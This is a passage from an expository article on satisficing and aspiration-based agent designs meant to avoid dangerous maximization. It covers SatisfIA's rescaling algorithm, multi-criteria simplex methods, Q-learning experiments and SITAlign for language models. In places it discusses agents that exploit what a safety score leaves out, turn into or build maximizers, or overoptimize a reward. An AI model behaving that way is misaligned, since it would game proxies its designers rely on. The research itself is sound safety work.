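Another possible defense is to add thresholds that a maximizer of a single quantity would violate. A butler that turns itself into a temperature maximizer will soon exceed its limits on time and cost, so a butler with all three thresholds may not turn itself into one. With enough criteria, a maximizer of almost any one of them would fail on the others.

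But if any available plan has a joint success probability P(A) of at least p, an agent that maximizes P(A) will also reach p, because the highest available P(A) is at least as high. This assumes that becoming a maximizer has no downside and that the agent calculates correctly. Any new criterion becomes part of A, so the maximizer takes it into account along with the rest.

Separate probability requirements can also rule out an agent that maximizes the probability of joint success. In the hospital example, only plan Y had a probability of at least 0.92 for both the heating and the lighting, but this agent chooses plan X. An agent that compares each plan's two probabilities with their requirements and maximizes the smaller margin chooses Y, which meets both requirements. The smaller margin is 0.90 − 0.92 = −0.02 for X and 0.94 − 0.92 = 0.02 for Y.

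This works for any list of minimum levels. If some policy meets them all, so does a policy that maximizes the smallest margin above those levels. Extra thresholds can therefore rule out some maximizers but not all, unless they also restrict how the agent searches or what it may build. *Mild optimization* argues that building a second AI that optimizes hard shouldn't count as a mild solution, even if it takes the first AI very little effort. Such a restriction is hard to write. In the discussion of Armstrong's 2011 post, one reply described coding "don't unleash (or become) a maximiser or something similar" as "very tricky".

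## Agents designed to meet several aspirations without maximizing

A ban on becoming or building a maximizer is hard to write. Another approach is to use a decision algorithm that gives the agent no reason to maximize. The first working hypothesis of Heitzig's SatisfIA project is that an advanced AI must not aim to maximize any function of the state or history of the world. The agent may still optimize some functions of its own policy, such as how random its choices are. This exception allows thresholds on expected values, which a function of the policy can always represent but an expected utility generally can't.

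The team also wants people to write the decision algorithm rather than let it emerge from training, so that they know its properties in advance. The team initially assumes that the agent already has a good model of the world.

### Hitting an average

In the simplest design, the agent has one criterion, such as the number of apples in the house, and aims to make the expected total equal a given aspiration. Before acting, it works backward from the end of the task to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each state and after each action.

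These bounds already allow a crude solution, in which the agent tosses a weighted coin to choose between the policy with the highest expected total and the one with the lowest. SatisfIA's example shows why this would be catastrophic. An AI asked to restore the pre-industrial climate, measured by global mean temperature, might randomize between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. If the coldest policy leads to −30°C and the hottest to 70°C, choosing the hot one with probability 0.44 gives an expected temperature of exactly 14°C.

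The actual algorithm looks for less extreme actions. In each state, the agent has a current aspiration and goes through five steps:

1. For each action, find the value in that action's range of attainable expected totals that is closest to the current aspiration. This is the action's own aspiration.
2. Pick one action whose aspiration is no higher than the current one, and another whose aspiration is no lower.
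3. Randomize between the two so that their aspirations average out to the current one.
4. Carry out the chosen action and observe the new state.
5. Work out how far up its range the action's aspiration was, and place the new aspiration equally far up the range of the new state.

In the project's main example, a butler goes shopping for apples. It can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives before closing time two-thirds of the time, or stay at home. At the market it buys either one or two packs of three apples. Suppose its aspiration is 2.5 apples.

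| Action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | Action's aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the butler picks staying and walking in step 2, it walks with probability 5/6, since 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. Its aspiration at the market is then 3, the lowest possible value there, so it buys one pack. If it picks staying and the bus, it always takes the bus, because the bus alone can achieve 2.5. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way through the bus's range of 2 to 4, a butler that reaches the market in time aspires to 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. It buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. Its expected total is 2/3 × 3.75, again 2.5.

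If the world model predicts the effects of actions correctly, and the first aspiration is between the lowest and highest attainable expected totals (here 0 and 6), the algorithm guarantees that the expected total equals that aspiration. The proof works backward from the last step. Randomizing preserves the average because the probabilities are chosen to do so. Rescaling preserves it because an action's range is the average of the ranges that may follow it, so points a quarter of the way up each of those ranges average to the point a quarter of the way up the action's range.

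The guarantee fails if the model is wrong. If the bus has only a 50% chance of arriving in time, the second plan brings home 1.875 apples on average. Even with a correct model, no single trip yields 2.5 apples. This is acceptable for a household that shops every week and adjusts each aspiration to the food it has left, but less so for an agent restoring the climate, which it can do only once.

### How much freedom is left

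A butler that wants as many apples as possible must walk and buy two packs, but one that aims for a particular average can choose among many policies. Three probabilities describe each policy in this example: those of walking, taking the bus, and buying two packs at the market. The policies that yield exactly 2.5 apples on average form a surface in this three-dimensional space, and those that yield between 2 and 3 fill a solid region. SatisfIA makes the same point about policies in general and argues that designers should use the freedom to choose among them to make the agent safer.

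One use is to reduce the variation in the result. The agent could favor actions whose own aspirations are close to the current one. This is easy to calculate, but it can increase the variation instead. The agent would favor the bus, whose aspiration is exactly 2.5. The bus plan brings home no apples with probability 1/3, three with probability 1/2 and six with probability 1/6, for a variance of 4.25, while randomizing between walking and staying has a variance of only 1.25. To reduce the variance reliably, the agent has to look ahead to what it will do at the market.

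### Several criteria at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024; slightly corrected in 2025) extends the method to any number of criteria. Each policy has a vector of expected totals, with one entry for each of the d criteria. The agent's aspiration is a convex, flat-sided set of acceptable vectors, and a policy succeeds if its vector lies in that set.

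If each criterion has its own lower and upper limits, the set of acceptable outcomes is a box. The set can also have sloping sides, where the limit on one criterion depends on another. For example, an order for ten apples or oranges in any combination, at no more than €1 each on average, links the permitted cost to the number of pieces of fruit. Any trade-off is part of the set from the start, and the agent never combines the criteria into a single score.

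The set of attainable vectors is also convex, but its shape can be very complicated. Dima and colleagues replace it with a simplex, which is an interval for one criterion, a triangle for two, and a tetrahedron for three. For d criteria, the simplex has d + 1 corners, and each corner is the vector of expected totals of one reference policy. With one criterion, the reference policies can be the minimizing and maximizing ones from the apple example.

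To find the reference policies, the algorithm starts from an attainable point in the aspiration set. It builds policies one at a time, aiming each roughly at the side of the point that earlier policies left uncovered, until d + 1 of them surround the point. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long this takes, so they tested it on random environments with ten time steps, two actions per state and two possible results per action. In 1,000 simulations for each number of criteria from one to eight, the algorithm tried fewer than 2d + 1 policies on average.

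Once it has its reference policies, the agent makes each decision as follows:

1. It draws a line from the center of its current aspiration set to each corner of the simplex, and lists the actions whose own simplices touch that line.
2. It picks one action freely from all those available, and one from each of the d + 1 lists.
3. For each of these candidates, it shifts a copy of the aspiration set until the copy fits inside the action's simplex, and shrinks it if necessary.
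4. It chooses probabilities for the candidates that keep the average of their aspiration sets inside the current one, and makes the probability of the freely chosen action as large as possible.
5. It draws one of the candidates at random, carries it out, and remembers the aspiration set that goes with it.

When the agent sees the new state, it moves this set to the corresponding place in that state's simplex and shrinks it again if it doesn't fit.

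Suppose that in a simplified last step, the butler wants an average of two apples and two oranges. Its three reference actions are going to a stall that sells apples in bags of six, going to a stall that sells oranges in bags of six, and going home. It has freely chosen a grocer whose mixed bag contains three apples and one orange. It can go to the grocer with probability at most 2/3, because a higher probability would bring the average above two apples. It goes to the orange stall with probability 2/9 and home with probability 1/9, which gives two of each fruit on average. If anything from one to three of each fruit is acceptable, it can go to the grocer every time.

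A larger aspiration set leaves the agent freer, but a set that fills most of the simplex is harder to fit inside an action's simplex without shrinking, because there is little room to move it. One schedule that Dima and colleagues suggest reduces the set's volume by an equal amount at each step until only a point is left. They also describe a variant that cuts off the parts that don't fit instead of shrinking the whole set. This preserves more options, but the set can gain up to d + 1 new sides at each step, so they expect this variant to be slower.

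The method takes much less computation than searching through all policies, whose number grows exponentially with the number of states. Calculating the reference policies takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. The time for each later decision doesn't depend on the number of states. It is proportional to the number of actions and, if the aspiration set is a simplex, to about the fourth power of the number of criteria.

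The guarantee holds only if the model is correct, the aspiration set overlaps the reference simplex, and the environment has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one. Including the time in each state ensures that no state repeats. A supplement to the paper shows one run on a five-by-five grid, where an agent with two criteria makes ten moves and its last aspiration is still inside the first. This run shows that the algorithm works in a simple case, but no experiment in the paper measures whether the resulting behavior is safer than a maximizer's.

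### Safety criteria for the free choice

In step 2, any rule can pick the free candidate, and Dima and colleagues use this opening for safety. Let g₁(a), g₂(a) and so on measure how worrying an action a is in various respects. They suggest choosing a with a probability proportional to

exp(−β × (α₁g₁(a) + α₂g₂(a) + …)),

where the weights α set the importance of each criterion and β controls how strongly the agent avoids high scores. They advise against simply choosing the action with the lowest score, because that would be another maximizer. They also consider some randomness protective in itself, on the grounds that a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

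The butler's choice depends heavily on β. Suppose plans A, B, C and J for the tea have disruption scores of 2, 5, 3 and 0, and J scores 0 only because the score ignores the neighbor's kitchen. Under this rule, the butler chooses J 25% of the time with β = 0, about 32% with β = 0.1 and about 84% with β = 1. A designer who trusts the score should set β high, but a high β also gives the agent more chances to exploit what the score leaves out. A low β avoids this, but then the result depends on how many of the available actions are harmful.

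One of the proposed criteria is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the future could become if the agent malfunctioned or decided to cause trouble. It is the highest entropy of the future that any policy could produce. If each action has only one possible result, this is the natural logarithm of the number of different courses of action still open to the agent, so a state with eight scores 2.08 and a state with two scores 0.69. An agent that avoids high scores will tend to avoid positions that leave it many options, which is roughly the opposite of seeking power. The criterion doesn't depend on anyone's values, but it gives eight harmless futures the same score as eight terrible ones.

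Another criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, which might be learned by observing people do similar tasks. It would probably penalize borrowing the neighbor's pressure cooker to make tea, even if no one had considered the neighbor, because few people make tea that way.

These criteria don't fully control what the agent does, because the free candidate may have a probability well below 1. In the fruit example, a third of the probability went to corrective actions. The agent can apply safety criteria to those too, but it has to choose them from shorter lists, and a list may contain nothing safe.

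### Does the reduction still apply?

No expected utility on final results can describe the apple butler's goal or a threshold on an average, for the same reason. Any utility that made it optimal to walk with probability 5/6 and otherwise stay at home would also make it optimal to bring home three apples every time, which misses the target of 2.5. The half-space argument shows that an aspiration set for several criteria generally doesn't reduce to one expected utility with a cutoff either.

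The butler also has no reason to keep checking its work. Because it aims at an average, it gains nothing by becoming more certain that it has three apples, unlike an agent that maximizes the probability of success.

The design still involves a good deal of maximization. To find the ends of the apple range, the agent has to calculate the policies that get the most and the fewest apples. With several criteria, each corner of the true attainable set corresponds to a policy that maximizes some weighted sum of them. SatisfIA defines a maximizer by its algorithm, and under that definition calculating these policies doesn't make the agent a maximizer, because it uses them as reference points and doesn't automatically carry them out. But they remain in its memory, so if a bug in step 5 always placed the new aspiration at the top of its range, the butler would follow the maximizing policy from then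 on.

The correct algorithm can also lead to maximizing. Suppose a wholesaler offers to deliver exactly twelve apples, and the butler wants five on average. In step 2 the butler happens to pick the wholesaler and the bus. Taking the bus can yield at most 4 apples, so the aspiration for that option is set to 4, and the butler takes the bus with probability 7/8. It can then reach 4 only by getting as many apples as possible, so it will buy two packs at the market. For the rest of the trip it behaves like an apple maximizer. It could have avoided this by picking the walk, whose range includes 5. An aspiration at the top of the attainable range is worse, because the butler then has to maximize throughout.

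With one criterion, a satisficer that aims for an expected total of at least some level is a special case of this design. Its first aspiration is the interval from that level up to the highest attainable total. Dima and colleagues point out that this interval may shrink during the task, and its upper end may fall below the highest total still attainable. The agent then avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

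Rescaling also solves Sally's problem on the game show, much as the adjustable constraint of Carpentier and colleagues does. Before the coin toss, her range is 8.5 to 9 paperclips. An aspiration of 9 is at the top of that range, so it becomes 10 if she wins. With an aspiration of 8.75, she would aim for 9.5 after a win by choosing at random between 9 and 10.

None of this rules out the ice age. A policy that randomizes between two disasters can meet the expectation exactly, and only the rules for choosing candidates could prevent the agent from using it. A designer can limit the probability of an ice age to, say, one in a million by adding a criterion that is 1 if an ice age happens and 0 if it doesn't. Dima and colleagues describe such aspirations, which set minimum probabilities for desirable events and maximum probabilities for undesirable ones. They would work well for disasters that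 somebody has thought to list. A designer can also set the required probability that the tea meets all its thresholds by treating the indicator utility I as one of the criteria.

### Learning to hit an aspiration

In complicated environments, an agent can't calculate the bounds exactly and has to learn them. Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, tried this with Q-learning, in which an agent gradually improves its estimates of the return it can expect from each action. The work came out of a bachelor's internship under Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (*Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

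In the first version, the agent chose actions in every state so that its expected return was a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest. It maximized when λ = 1 and minimized when λ = 0. The overall return can't be reliably predicted from λ, however. In one small environment with a maximum of 20, the expected return was 20λ², so an agent with λ = 0.5 had an expected return of 5 instead of 10, half the maximum.

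The simple method of subtracting each reward from the target as it arrives can leave the agent with a target it can't reach. Suppose an agent has a target of 10, and its first action either brings 15, after which it can't lose anything, or leads to a state from which it can finish with exactly 10. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the agent averages 12.5. Rescaling the aspiration avoids this in theory, because the agent compensates in advance on the branch where it still can.

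In the experiments, however, simple subtraction gave more stable results than rescaling. An ordinary Q-learner can do well with inaccurate estimates as long as the best action has the highest one. Rescaling requires accurate estimates of the lowest return, the highest return and the return from the agent's own policy, and errors in one set affect the others during training. In one environment of simulated slot machines, the estimates were too low at first, so the agent compensated by choosing maximizing actions early in training, whatever its target was.

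Dumas then trained the upper and lower bounds separately. After 100,000 steps the policies behind the bounds had settled, but the estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling did as well as subtraction in a boat-racing game and with the slot machines, though the method still did poorly on an empty grid. This may be because the lower bound was learned mostly from standing in one corner and the upper bound from walking to the exit, so neither was accurate in the places where the other was trained. Dumas didn't test this explanation.

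The results were promising for slot machines and disappointing in more complex environments. A year later, Dima and colleagues wrote that preliminary experiments with a single criterion suggested that learning the reference policies was viable. They gave no figures and left learning with several criteria to future work.

Other recent work on learning with aspiration levels has different aims. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a rule that values each action by its share of past trials multiplied by the amount by which its average reward exceeds the aspiration level. Suppose an agent has used one slot machine for 80% of its trials, with an average reward of 0.7, and another for 20%, with an average of 0.5. If the aspiration level is 0.6, their values are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02, so the agent stays with the first. If the level is 0.9, the values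 are −0.16 and −0.08, and the agent switches to the second machine because it has tried that one less. It switches back once it has used the second machine enough. The study finds that the agent keeps exploring when the aspiration level is too high, and examines the effect of adjusting the level from experience, much as Simon proposed.

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* assumes that people who demonstrate a task settle for what they find acceptable. A novice, for example, may be content with a slow, jerky moon landing as long as the lander doesn't crash. The method trains a policy to surpass the demonstrators' aspiration levels rather than stop once it reaches them.

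### Steering an average into a target set

David Blackwell's theory of approachability (1956) covers repeated games against an opponent or an unpredictable environment, where each round yields a vector of payoffs. A player can approach a set if some strategy brings its average payoff vector into the set in the long run, whatever the opponent does. *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2004) combines this theory with reinforcement learning for agents that don't know their environment in advance.

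When the average payoff vector is outside the target set, the agent finds the direction to the nearest point in the set. It then converts the payoff vector into a single number that measures progress in that direction, and follows the policy with the best worst-case result. When the average is inside the set, the agent may do anything.

For a single criterion, this is like controlling a greenhouse's temperature with only a heater and a cooler. Suppose the heater gives 30°C, the cooler gives 10°C, and the average must be between 18°C and 22°C. After one period of heating and one of cooling, the average is 20°C and the agent is free to choose either. If it heats again, the average rises to 23.3°C, so it must then cool, which brings the average back to 20°C. The average stays close to its range, but the greenhouse is always at either 30°C or 10°C, which may well kill the plants.

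To fix this, Mannor and Shimkin suggest adding a criterion that is 1 whenever the current temperature is out of range and 0 otherwise, and requiring its average to approach zero. This applies the threshold to each temperature before averaging, as the indicator utility does. It can't save the tomatoes here, because neither the heater nor the cooler ever produces an acceptable temperature, but it stops the agent from counting the alternation as a success.

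With two criteria, such as temperature and humidity, the agent might have to steer in any of infinitely many directions. Mannor and Shimkin prove that a finite number is enough to get within any chosen distance of the target, so the agent can run a separate learning algorithm for each. In a simulated greenhouse where the weather worked against the agent, nine directions were enough. In three runs of 100,000 steps, the agent reached the target set and stayed mostly along its edge, although no policy that ignored the running average could have guaranteed this.

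Whenever it is steering, this agent maximizes a single number, but which number it maximizes depends on its position. No fixed weighted sum could replace this changing objective, because an agent that always valued heat positively would never cool the greenhouse. The agent still isn't mild, since it pushes as hard as it can in one direction until the average is back in the set. Its guarantee is stronger than SatisfIA's in one respect, because it covers the actual average and not just its expected value. But the guarantee requires a task that goes on indefinitely and keeps returning to some reference state, so it doesn't apply to an agent that acts only once.

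The method can also maximize one criterion subject to limits on others, by looking for the smallest target set that the agent can approach. Mannor and Shimkin tested this on a queue with room for nine messages. The agent earned more reward when the queue was shorter, and could serve messages at a low or a high rate, but its average service rate had to stay below a limit. With limits of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, the estimated highest rewards were 3.45, 3.92 and 4.02, and the agent's average reward and service rate typically ended up at the corner of the target set. Such an agent uses its whole service allowance if doing so raises its reward.

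### Maximizing one reward above thresholds on the rest

In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues use "satisficing" to describe a language model that maximizes one reward while keeping others above thresholds. Their method, SITAlign, works while the model is writing and doesn't require retraining. It chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) to maximize the expected score for a primary criterion, such as helpfulness, minus a penalty for departing from a reference model's behavior. The expected score for every other criterion must reach its threshold.

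Chehade and colleagues first tested whether a threshold makes sense for harmlessness. They used a model with seven billion parameters to generate answers to prompts from a safety dataset, scored the answers with a reward model on a scale from −36 to 0, and used GPT-4 to classify which ones were harmless. GPT-4 classified more than 90% of the answers that scored at least −12 as harmless. The researchers concluded that answers above this level were good enough and that the score did not need to be higher.

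SITAlign enforces the thresholds with Lagrange multipliers, which are weights on the secondary scores. A weight is zero if the model meets that threshold with room to spare, and positive if the threshold restricts it. For any given weights, the model favors tokens with a high weighted sum of scores, so at each step it is a weighted-score maximizer. Unlike in the multi-objective method that Chehade and colleagues compare it with, the weights follow from the thresholds and can change from token to token. Calculating them exactly would take too long, so SITAlign approximates them and considers only ten tokens at a time. Chehade and colleagues prove bounds on how much this loses in a measure that combines the reward with the constraints, but these bounds do not guarantee that the model always meets its thresholds.

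SITAlign was tested on three pairs of criteria: helpfulness with a threshold on harmlessness, helpfulness with a threshold on humor, and summary quality with a threshold on faithfulness. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of a baseline model, and the results were reported as the rate of wins and ties. Each threshold was set to correspond to a rate of 50% on the secondary criterion. Compared with the multi-objective method, SITAlign improved the rate for helpfulness by 22.3% with the harmlessness threshold and by about 10% with the humor threshold, and it also did better on summary quality. The multi-objective method scored higher on the secondary criteria, as expected, because it keeps rewarding improvements beyond the threshold.

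Raising the harmlessness threshold made the model less helpful. It also made the model more harmless at first, but that gain then leveled off. This supports the view that maximizing harmlessness can sacrifice helpfulness for little gain in harmlessness. However, the evidence depends on GPT-4's judgment and on fairly small models.

The first experiment was about individual answers that score at least −12, but the constraint applies to the expected score. A model whose answers score 0 half the time and −24 the other half averages −12 and so meets the threshold, although half its answers are in the range that GPT-4 less often judged harmless. Requiring each answer to score at least −12 with a given probability would match the experiment better.

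SITAlign maximizes helpfulness within its thresholds, just as the butler makes the hottest tea its limits allow. If the helpfulness score is a poor measure of what people want, the thresholds prevent only the failures they cover, and the main restraint on other failures is the penalty for departing from the reference model. Chehade and colleagues leave open whether satisficing can reduce reward overoptimization, in which a model raises a score so far that the score stops reflecting what people want.
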